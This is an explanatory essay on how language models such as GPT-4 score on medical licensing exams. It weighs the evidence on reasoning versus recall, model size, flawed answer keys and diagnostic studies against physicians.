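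Thapa and colleagues used a small language model to sort 12,609 questions from 11 sets into reasoning and knowledge questions. They fine-tuned it on MedXpertQA, a very hard set that experts had already labelled this way. On 100 held-out questions, half of each kind, the model matched 81% of the labels and a medical expert matched 79%. The model is therefore about as good as an expert at this task, but experts often disagree about which questions need reasoning.

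Question length alone predicted 72% of the labels, and it sometimes misled the classifier. The classifier put a long case about a woman with diabetes under reasoning, although the question only asks which test screens for kidney damage. It put a question of fewer than 30 words under knowledge, although the expert had labelled it as reasoning. That question describes a boy with bleeding gums and joints, whose uncles have the same problem, and asks which clotting factor he lacks, so an examinee first has to recognise haemophilia.

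The table gives the share of reasoning-heavy questions in six of the sets and GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind.

| Question set | Reasoning-heavy (%) | GPT-4o, knowledge-heavy (%) | GPT-4o, reasoning-heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.4 | 91.1 | 86.9 |
| MedMCQA | 8.5 | 77.9 | 74.8 |
| MMLU, health and biology | 11.7 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| *The Lancet* | 31.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 45.4 | 74.2 | 83.9 |
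| MedXpertQA | 68.3 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| **All 11 sets** | 32.8 | 73.0 | 58.5 |

Thapa and colleagues emphasise that only 32.8% of the questions require complex reasoning. That figure depends heavily on which question sets are included, since MedMCQA alone supplies a third of the questions. The share is twice as high for MedQA, the set most like the USMLE.

They also conclude that models do worse on reasoning, and GPT-4o did score 14.5 points lower overall on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge-heavy ones. But most of that gap reflects the difficulty of one question set, MedXpertQA. It supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones, and models do badly on both kinds in that set. In *Medmarks*, the average score across models was about 24% on MedXpertQA and 78% on MedQA. Without MedXpertQA, GPT-4o answered about 81% of the reasoning-heavy questions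 correctly and 78% of the knowledge-heavy ones. The other four general-purpose models in the comparison also did better on the reasoning-heavy questions once MedXpertQA was excluded.

Within MedQA, GPT-4o scored 4.2 points lower on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones, a real but small difference. When Thapa and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to think step by step, its score rose by 4.7 points on reasoning-heavy questions, less than the 8.5-point rise on knowledge-heavy ones.

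The study did not test the original GPT-4, but its labels show that simple fact questions can't account for the model's score. With four options, GPT-4 answered about 1,004 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly. Even if it got all 440 knowledge-heavy questions right, it must also have got at least 564 of the 833 reasoning-heavy ones right, or 68%. However, the labels describe what a question demands of a person, and a model may have linked the question directly to the answer where a student would need two steps.

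### What fits into a single pass

When GPT-4 answered with a single token, it had to do any inference in one pass through its network. Each layer of the network works on the output of the one before it, so the fixed number of layers limited the length of a chain of inference. Two steps could fit if earlier layers worked out the diagnosis and later ones used it.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from "small pupils" to the end of the question, and an MLP processes the information at each position. Researchers commonly think that much of a model's factual knowledge is in the MLP weights, though the details are far from settled. On this account, a fact is a tendency of the weights to turn one pattern of activity into another, rather than an entry in a list that the network searches. For example, when the patterns for "Texas"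 and "capital" are both active, later layers produce a pattern that favours "Austin". Recalling a fact is therefore also a calculation, which makes it hard to separate retrieval from inference inside the network.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The researchers found activity for Texas, which the prompt does not mention, and replaced it with activity for California recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so it had evidently been using Texas as a step towards its answer. The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which shows that a model can use both routes at once.

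### Chaining facts without written steps

One success with Dallas and Austin does not show that models can generally do this, because the two names appear together in many texts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may link the first and last items of a chain because they appeared together in its training data. They therefore excluded questions where this might have happened.

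Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that combine unrelated facts. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%.

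GPT-4's 9.7% is startlingly low beside its 78.87% on MedQA, where it also wrote no steps. Several differences help to explain the gap:

- MedQA shows the right answer among four options, while the element question has to be answered from scratch.
- Some of the failures may come from missing facts. Many questions use fairly obscure ones, such as the day of the month on which an Oscar winner was born, and the post doesn't report how many of the single facts GPT-4 knew.
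- Medical facts are closely related. Textbooks discuss a disease, its signs and its treatment on the same page, which gives a model many chances to learn direct links.
- Findings in a case often point to the same diagnosis side by side, instead of forming a chain.

The last difference may matter a lot, because Greenblatt found that models were better at retrieving several facts and adding them up than at chaining the same number of steps. The mechanic's pupils, sweat and wheeze each suggest the same poisoning, so a model can combine them in parallel and then needs only one more step to reach the drug.

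Still, if GPT-4 could rarely chain two unrelated facts in a single pass, it is unlikely to have reached most of its exam answers through long chains of inference. Short, familiar steps and direct links are more plausible.

Other experiments also suggest this ability is limited. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts that no other text could have linked. The models failed to combine two made-up facts without written steps but could succeed when one was real. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights barely beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years, even though the prompt contained all the facts. These models are much smaller than InstructGPT, which has 175 billion weights, so the result may not hold for GPT-4.

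*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the network correctly retrieved the bridge entity (the middle step), but its later layers often did not use it. On a medical question, a model could identify organophosphate poisoning internally and still choose an inhaler.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never named

Lindsey and colleagues also provide the most detailed look inside a model during a medical case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances".

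The findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure in pregnancy, and disturbed vision is one of its warning signs. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia. To find out whether the model represented it anyway, the researchers took three steps:

1. They trained a replacement model that approximates the original but consists of "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as a disease or a symptom.
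2. They drew an attribution graph, a map of which features activated which others on the way to the answer.
3. They suppressed features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the map predicted.

Preeclampsia features were active before the model wrote its first word. The pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure features, and the other findings contributed less. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the condition, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

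In the graph, the answer "visual disturbances" depended on an intermediate diagnosis. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains, the graph should have run straight from the words of the prompt to the answer if the model had merely repeated medical text based on superficial statistics.

The trace is good evidence that a language model can infer an unstated diagnosis and use it to reach an answer without writing anything down. It is weaker evidence of careful reasoning, because the first step looks much like pattern matching. The model relied mostly on pregnancy and high blood pressure, which any student would associate with preeclampsia.

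The other cases were less clear. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model suggested asking about a stiff neck, and features for bleeding around the brain contributed to the answer. Features for meningitis were also active, although that diagnosis was not particularly likely. For a man with swollen ankles and increasing breathlessness, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from his symptoms, but those for a blocked heart artery received hardly any, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They conclude that such answers often rest on many rules of thumb applied in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

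Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also acknowledge that the published cases are successes and that the replacement model is imperfect. All four medical cases are textbook ones without answer options, so they don't show how a model chooses an answer letter after reaching a diagnosis. There is no comparable study of GPT-4, and outsiders can't carry one out because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

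### Tracing work since then

In 2026, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, by Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, extended the search to 11 open models. They used hospital discharge summaries, which professional coders had labelled by diagnosis, and looked for features that respond to one of 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulation. In the Qwen models, the best single feature was more active on a summary from its category than on one from outside it in about 80% to 92% of comparisons.

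These features respond to a patient's story more than to medical vocabulary. Of the ten best features for a category, only two or three were active when the text was just the name of a diagnosis. Strengthening a category's activity also changed the models' behavior, and in a realistic test it gave the Qwen models one to two more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. But a category like "circulation" is much broader than preeclampsia, and the study does not trace the steps models take to answer individual exam questions.

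A model can represent a finding without using it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that read chest X-rays. Two of them almost never reported a collapsed lung, yet a simple statistical test on their internal activity could distinguish X-rays with the condition from those without it about 72% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The suppression experiment on preeclampsia is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the features than their presence alone.

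Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a small part of a model's activity to the thoughts that people can put into words. According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the work, this part has a causal role in multi-step tasks but is not involved in recalling simple facts. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities. If exam questions divide in the same way, blocking this activity during a medical test would give a direct estimate of how many of Claude's answers depend on more than recall, though GPT-4 may work differently.

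### How physicians think

Pattern matching is also a large part of medical expertise. In a short research review, Thapa and colleagues describe dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (Type I) from slow, analytical thinking (Type II). Experienced doctors have "illness scripts", mental outlines of how a disease usually presents, and in routine cases they recognise the disease without formally testing hypotheses. Explicit analysis becomes important when the first impression doesn't fit the case.

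In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), the physicians who wrote the cases also recorded the main kind of reasoning each one required. They labeled 57 cases as recognition of a familiar clinical picture and 55 as step-by-step reasoning from the findings. They say recognition works well for simple and typical cases, but only for a doctor with a solid clinical background.

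If GPT-4 recognised preeclampsia or organophosphate poisoning from a familiar set of findings, it did what a good doctor often does. The pattern-matching view depends on a stronger claim, that the model fails to notice when the pattern doesn't fit. The test with the patient who had no brain supports that claim for several later models. GPT-4 also had little room to reconsider because it had to answer with only a letter, like a doctor who had to give a diagnosis immediately after reading the case.

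Thapa and colleagues tested whether models can recover from a wrong first answer. They began each model's response with a wrong answer, some doubt about it and a promise to think again. The overall score of MedReason, a small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. GPT-4o fell from 68.2% to 63.7%, while the reasoning model o4-mini stayed at about 74%. Good models can therefore abandon a wrong first answer when the response already expresses doubt about it. The test doesn't show whether they would have doubted it unprompted, which is the harder part for doctors too.

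### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The most direct test would repeat the swap from Texas to California on exam questions. Researchers would take two-step questions in which the diagnosis is unstated, replace the model's activity for the true diagnosis with its activity for another, and see which option it chose. If the model had worked through the diagnosis, it should switch to the drug for the substituted disease, but if it had gone straight from the findings to the drug, its answer should stay the same. The questions would have to be a random sample, since handpicked successes can't show how often a model uses each method. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automates much of the tracing and labelling, is meant to make it possible to study more examples and larger models.

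A second test needs no access to the network. Researchers would ask for each step separately as well as for the whole chain, without answer options. Suppose a model gets from findings to diagnosis in a share *p*₁ of cases and from diagnosis to mechanism in a share *p*₂. If it can reach the answer only through the diagnosis, and errors in the two steps are unrelated, its score on the whole question should be at most about

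*p*₁ × *p*₂.

If GPT-4 gets each of two independent steps right 90% of the time, it should get both right 81% of the time. A clearly higher score on the whole question would mean that the model can reach the answer without completing both steps. The most informative questions would be those it answers correctly even though it can't name the diagnosis.

Researchers could teach a model that a made-up drug treats organophosphate poisoning and blocks a certain receptor, then give it the mechanic's case and ask how his treatment works. No text would link his small pupils to the new drug, so the model would have to work out the diagnosis first. The experiments with one made-up and one real fact suggest that some models could do this without writing out the steps. Only OpenAI could run the swap on GPT-4 as it was in March 2023, but anyone who still had access to that version could have run the second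 test.

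## Does model size explain the scores?

GPT-4 scored 27 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the official Sample Exam and 35 points higher on the Self-Assessments. Size was an obvious explanation, since a network with more weights can store more facts, and one with more layers can carry out more steps in a single pass. Nori and colleagues noted in 2023 that benchmark scores generally rise with scale, which they defined as model size, training data and computation together. They wrote that GPT-4 reportedly had far more weights and training data than GPT-3.5, and suggested that calibration might also improve with scale.

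Nori and colleagues cite OpenAI for the difference in size, but the company has published neither GPT-4's size nor the details of its training. One of the five researchers worked at OpenAI, so they may well be right about the size. But comparing two models that differ in size, data and training can't show which difference raised the scores. The gap between GPT-4's base and released versions suggests that tuning alone changes scores by several points.

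### One model in three sizes

A better test compares different sizes of the same model. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the Google paper that introduced Med-PaLM, does this for PaLM and for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained to follow instructions. The table gives their scores (%) when the prompt included a few solved examples.

| Question set | Model | 8 billion weights | 62 billion | 540 billion |
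|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options | PaLM | 25.7 | 40.9 | 58.9 |
| | Flan-PaLM | 35.4 | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | PaLM | 26.7 | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| | Flan-PaLM | 34.5 | 46.2 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | PaLM | 34.0 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| | Flan-PaLM | 67.6 | 77.2 | 79.0 |

On MedQA, the smallest PaLM did no better than guessing, while the largest came close to the 60% pass mark. Scores rose by about 18 points for PaLM and 14 for Flan-PaLM with each tenfold increase in size. Larger models also take more computation to train, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of computation here. Still, these results are much better evidence that scale matters than the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

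Instruction training helped the small models most. It added 9.7 points to the smallest model's MedQA score and only 1.4 to the largest's. On PubMedQA, where the prompt includes the abstract, it raised the smallest model's score by 33.6 points, to well above the score of the largest PaLM without instruction training. A model doesn't seem to need to be as large when the prompt supplies the facts.

GPT-4's zero-shot score on four-option MedQA was 28 points higher than GPT-3.5's. At PaLM's rate of 14 to 18 points per tenfold increase in size, GPT-4 would have to be roughly 35 to 115 times larger than GPT-3.5 for size alone to produce that gap. If GPT-3.5 was about as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, GPT-4 would need at least 6 trillion. The largest model of known size in the 2026 study by Nananukul and Kejriwal has 1.6 trillion. The GPT models may not have improved with size at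 the same rate as PaLM, but this rough estimate suggests that better data and training accounted for part of GPT-4's gain.

Training data already made a visible difference to scores in 2022. PubMedGPT, which had 2.7 billion parameters and trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, scored 50.3% on MedQA. GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, scored 33.3%. Galactica, with 120 billion parameters, scored 44.4%. Researchers did not test all these models in the same way.

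### Common facts and rare ones

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues examined how recall depends on model size and on how often a fact appears in the training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The count is approximate. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, about 60% contained relevant information.

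The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Size also mattered, since on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million weights.

To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions for which many documents had been removed. It changed little where there had been few documents to remove, because the first model had also done badly on those questions.

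Making a model larger is a very inefficient way to teach it rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ weights, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. That is too long an extrapolation to take literally. Putting a relevant Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt was much more efficient and greatly improved accuracy on rare facts.

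If language models learn medical facts the way they learn trivia, a licensing exam suits them well. It concentrates on conditions that every doctor should know, which textbooks, lecture notes and websites describe repeatedly. A small model could learn many of those facts from well-chosen text, though a large one would still do better on obscure ones.

Results from *Medmarks*, which tested 61 models, are consistent with larger models recalling more. On the easy part of MedConceptsQA, which tests knowledge of medical codes and so depends almost entirely on memory, large models averaged 94.5% and the smallest class 41.4%. On MedXpertQA, the gap was only about 14 points, but every size class did badly, which left little room for a larger gap. The small gap therefore doesn't show that size is unimportant for hard questions.

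### Small models in 2026

Model size can't explain some of the differences in MedQA scores. Qwen 3.5 9B, released in March 2026, has 9 billion weights and scored 91.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. GPT-4's base model scored 86.1% with five solved examples, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.2% with Medprompt. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, is almost as large as Qwen 3.5 9B but scored only 67.5%. MedGemma 4B, a medical model with half as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, scored 85.6%.

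The comparison with GPT-4's zero-shot 78.87% is uneven because GPT-4 answered with a single token, while the 2026 models wrote out their reasoning first. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question, counting the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B used about 1,700. Both received the same prompts, so nearly all the difference is text that Qwen wrote. Qwen's lead over Medprompt, which also included written reasoning, is less than two points.

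Written reasoning may also make up for small size more on some questions than on others. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights, 75 times as many as Qwen 3.5 9B. It scored three points lower than Qwen on MedQA (88.8%) but almost seven points higher on MedMCQA (80.8% against 74.1%). On MedMCQA's short questions, a model that never stored the relevant fact can't easily recover it by writing at length. The patient cases in MedQA contain more information to reason from. This is only a plausible reading, because the two models differ in other ways, but it fits what Kandpal and colleagues found about how models store facts.

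Some of Qwen's score may be specific to MedQA. On MedBullets, the newer set of exam-style cases, it scored 77.2%, nearly 15 points lower. All 14 models did worse on MedBullets, but the drop averaged 12.3 points for the smaller models and 7.7 for the larger ones. Training may have fitted the smaller models more closely to MedQA, or MedBullets may require more knowledge.

### Larger models from the same developer

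Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. Across all four question sets, the larger models scored an average of 8.7 points higher. The gap was 13.4 points on MedBullets and only 1.3 on PubMedQA, where the prompt contains the facts.

Some of these pairs differ in more than size. Meta's larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, came out nine months after Llama 3.1 8B, and its 22-point lead on MedQA raises the average considerably. The table shows only models that the same developer released within about a month of each other and whose sizes are public.

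| Smaller and larger model | Total weights (billions) | Lead on MedQA (points) | Lead on MedMCQA | Lead on MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B and 27B | 4 and 27 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 21 and 117 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 | 8 and 675 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 284 and 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and 35B | 9 and 35 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

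The larger model still scores higher in most of these pairs, but the size of the gain varies widely. The total number of weights is an imperfect measure of model size, because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen 3.5 35B uses about 3 billion per token, fewer than the 9B model, which may be why it scored no higher on MedQA.

When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, the larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points on the three sets they could use for this, and it grew in all six pairs. The options therefore seem to help smaller models more, perhaps because a model can recognise a fact that it doesn't know well enough to produce.

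The amount of written reasoning may account for some of that growth. Without the answer options, Qwen 3.5 9B used only about 530 tokens per question, a tenth of what it had used with them, while the larger Qwen 3.7 Plus still used about 1,950. This can't be the whole explanation, since the lead also grew for OpenAI and DeepSeek, whose smaller models used more tokens than their larger ones.

A larger model could also be ahead because it has memorised more test questions. To check this, the researchers looked at the questions that only the larger model in a pair had answered correctly. On average, it could rebuild these from their answer options 6.5 points less often than its other questions. This doesn't support the idea that memorisation produced the lead, but the check isn't conclusive, because harder questions are probably also harder to rebuild.

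Size was therefore probably one of several causes of GPT-4's scores. A small model can evidently score above 90% on MedQA if it is trained well and can write out its reasoning. The 2026 study did not test whether a model with 9 billion weights could match GPT-4's scores by answering, as GPT-4 did, with a single token.

### Little room left at the top

The four best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored between 94.0% and 94.7% on MedQA. With 1,273 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the test can't rank these four models. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. In 2024, o1-preview had already reached 96.0%.

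All 12 models in the main comparison, including Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered the same 668 MedQA questions, or 52% of the total. These questions no longer separate weak models from strong ones. This hides the effect of size, which may be one reason most of the leads in the table are larger on MedBullets than on MedQA.

The best score on MedMCQA was 83.8%, below the 90% that Nananukul and Kejriwal give for human experts. On PubMedQA it was 81.6%, barely above the 81.2% they list for GPT-4 in 2023. Progress there may have stalled because of the questions. In the Google paper, a single human rater scored 78% on PubMedQA, which the researchers took as a sign of a ceiling on scores.

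### Flawed questions and perfect scores

For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers had at least three US physicians answer every question in the MedQA test set and assess the official answer. Committees of three physicians agreed unanimously that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. They also agreed that another 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key and that 0.7% had more than one right answer. When a majority vote was enough, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, so the share depends heavily on how much agreement is required.

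If the three groups from the unanimous votes don't overlap, a doctor who was always right would lose 2.9 points to the wrong answer keys and perhaps 0.4 to the ambiguous questions. The doctor would lose another 2.9 points by guessing blindly on the incomplete questions, but nothing if they could infer the missing information. The expected score is therefore between about 94% and 97%, the same range as the scores of o1-preview and the best models in the 2026 study.

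Flawed questions have little effect on the assessment of GPT-4 in 2023. It missed 21% of MedQA questions zero-shot, and at most about a third of those errors can have been on questions that the physicians unanimously rejected. If a model misses only 5%, flawed questions could account for all of its errors.

A model can also gain marks on flawed questions. Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the full set and 91.8% after the researchers removed questions with missing information or wrong answer keys. The small increase implies that it matched the key on roughly four-fifths of the removed questions. The text may have been enough to answer those that lacked only a figure, but when the model matched a wrong key, it got credit for a wrong answer.

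In September 2026, TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reported that Darwin, a new model from the medical search company OpenEvidence, had a perfect score on MedQA. The company claimed this was the first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. But TechTarget reported that Darwin answered 660 questions, about half of the usual 1,273. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

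These percentages correspond to two, five and six errors. By McNemar's test, Darwin's lead over Claude Fable 5 could easily be due to chance (*z* = 1.4). Even a model that made no errors in 660 answers could have a true error rate of almost 0.5% on such questions.

If the 660 questions were a random half of MedQA, about 19 of them would have a wrong answer in the key. Darwin would have given the same wrong answer on all 19, and GPT-5.6 Sol on at least 13. Models could do this if they had memorised the key or learned from the same outdated sources as its writers. It seems more likely that the 660 questions exclude most of the faulty ones. If so, a perfect score would be less suspicious, but it wouldn't be comparable with scores on the full set. The physicians who checked MedQA may also have been wrong about some of the keys.

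An earlier perfect score shows how much the handling of the answer key can matter. In 2025, OpenEvidence announced that its system had scored 100% on the official Sample Exam. The company had left out the questions with images, corrected a recording error in the data from Kung and colleagues, and rejected the official answer to one Step 3 question, about the antidepressant bupropion. Under the official key, its system had missed that question. The company may well have been right, since seven independent psychiatrists agreed with the system's answer, and it also cited the drug's official label.

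Correcting an answer key is reasonable if reviewers check every question without knowing the models' answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the hardest questions in their four sets. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed, and for 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing these 125 questions did not change the ranking. But an audit limited to questions that models fail can raise their scores and never lower them, because it misses every wrong key that the models happened to match.

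## Do exam scores predict clinical work?

By late 2026, the best models missed so few MedQA questions that the test was of little use for comparing them. In more direct tests of clinical work, models now match or beat physicians on several diagnostic tasks. But models with high exam scores have helped their users far less than those scores would suggest, and models that can state a guideline often fail to apply it to a particular patient.

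### Why the exam works for people

An exam's construct validity, or how well it measures what its users want to measure, depends on who takes it. A student who reads about heart failure also learns on the ward how to question a breathless patient and when to call for help, so the exam can concentrate on knowledge, but a language model has had no such training.

Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* that doctors must complete medical school and residency as well as pass the USMLE, and that this training demands abilities that are critical to safe care but that the exam does not assess. All five researchers worked at the NBME, which develops the exam. By their account, GPT-4's 84% would only partly meet one of these three requirements, the exam.

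The USMLE program had made a related point in its February 2023 statement on ChatGPT. It objected that the practice questions do not represent the full depth and breadth of the exam, so the studies had only partly tested some important abilities. It also wanted to examine the questions that ChatGPT got wrong.

Yaneva and colleagues began their test that same month. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, 377 Sample Exam questions three times each. It scored 61–64% on Step 1, 68–72% on Step 2, and 58–64% on Step 3. It answered 76 of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

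The researchers also knew from real candidates' results that the samples for Steps 1 and 2 were about as difficult as live exams, but that the Step 3 sample was notably easier. ChatGPT would therefore probably have scored below 60% on a live Step 3 in at least two of the three runs. The easier sample may also explain why Step 3 was GPT-4's best part of the Sample Exam but its worst part of the Self-Assessments.

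Passing is also a low bar for comparing GPT-4 with doctors in training, because first-time candidates from accredited US medical schools score on average about two standard deviations above the passing standard.

### What people and models find hard

If an exam measured the same thing in people and models, both should tend to miss roughly the same questions. Yaneva and colleagues compared ChatGPT's marks with the share of candidates who had answered each question correctly. The correlation averaged 0.22 on Step 1, 0.23 on Step 2 and 0.03 on Step 3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. A single right-or-wrong mark is a coarse measure of difficulty, so the figures would have been well below 1 in any case. ChatGPT correctly answered only 32% of the 25 questions on statistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, compared with 67% of the rest.

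A study from October 2026 repeats the comparison with much stronger models. Spain selects graduates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy through four parallel multiple-choice exams. García-Hidalgo (2026) gave 839 questions from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, and to three Claude 4.5 models. Each answered with a neutral prompt and with an expert prompt, for a total of 12 configurations. The best got 795 questions right, or 94.8%. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, so that exam trick can't explain the result.

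For 828 of the questions, García-Hidalgo compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, here the questions ordered from easiest to hardest for candidates and for configurations. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

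Part of the shortfall comes from how easy the exams were for the models. All 12 configurations correctly answered 668 of the 828 questions, so these questions tie for easiest among the models, however much they differ for people. If a share *t* of the questions ties in this way and the two orderings otherwise agree perfectly, the correlation can reach at most about

√(1 − *t*³).

With *t* = 0.807, the ceiling is 0.69. García-Hidalgo also simulated a case where people and models found the same questions hard and the models were simply better by a uniform amount, which gave a correlation of 0.63. The real correlation is well below that, so the ties don't explain all of the difference.

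Some questions must therefore be hard for people for reasons that affect models less, and vice versa. A model may easily answer a question about a rare syndrome that most candidates have forgotten if many of its training texts described the syndrome. Images probably cause more difficulty for models than for people, since the models did worse on questions with images even when they received the images.

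A candidate who gets the hard questions right usually knows what the easy ones test as well. An examiner can less safely assume this of a model, because its few errors may fall on points that most students know.

The correlation does not show that models recall answers without reasoning, because someone who reasons well but had a different education might also find different questions hard. García-Hidalgo adds that the results neither establish how models perform in the clinic nor invalidate the exams for human candidates. The study also covers only one year and two companies' models, with one run per configuration.

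### Diagnosing from a written case

GPT-4 did well on written cases that had no answer options. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* reports that the model named the right main diagnosis in 44 of 45 cases, which ranged from conditions people can treat at home to emergencies. The physicians did so in 41 of 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, set a more demanding task. They used six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been released publicly, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorised them. For each case, the test-taker had to propose three diagnoses, list the findings for and against each one, choose the most likely and suggest up to three next steps. Graders marked every part without knowing which group an answer came from.

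GPT-4 had a median score of 92% with a zero-shot prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. Physicians using their ordinary resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, scored 74%. GPT-4's result rests on only three runs of the six cases, and its estimated lead of 16 points has a confidence interval from 2 to 30. Even so, the result is some of the best evidence that GPT-4 could do more than pick from a list, because GPT-4 also had to weigh findings that counted against its own diagnoses.

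The strongest favourable results are for o1-preview, the reasoning model that scored 96.0% on MedQA. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared it with physicians on diagnostic and management problems. Reason magazine's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026) reports that the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of the case studies, compared with about 30% for physicians. On five further cases, which asked what to do next, the model averaged 89% and the physicians 34%.

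Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model on 76 real cases from an emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model had only the electronic records and the limited information available to physicians at the time. Two physicians diagnosed the same cases, and two others judged the diagnoses without knowing who or what had produced them. At triage, when a patient has just arrived, the model's diagnosis was exactly or very nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the model did at least as well as the physicians at every later stage.

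The model's lead over the better of the two physicians is nine cases. By McNemar's test, that is statistically significant only if the model's and the physician's results differed on no more than about 20 of the 76 cases, so the lead could be luck. The consistency across tasks is harder to attribute to luck. The emergency cases also avoid one of the main objections to exam questions, which is that someone has tidied them up. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

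The o1-preview model had a very high exam score and also diagnosed well from written records. But diagnosis is only part of clinical work, and models could still fall short in gathering information, working with a person or acting safely.

### Gathering information

A written case contains findings that someone else chose to collect. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that cases clinicians have selected and summarised do not test whether a model can interview a patient or decide which data to collect.

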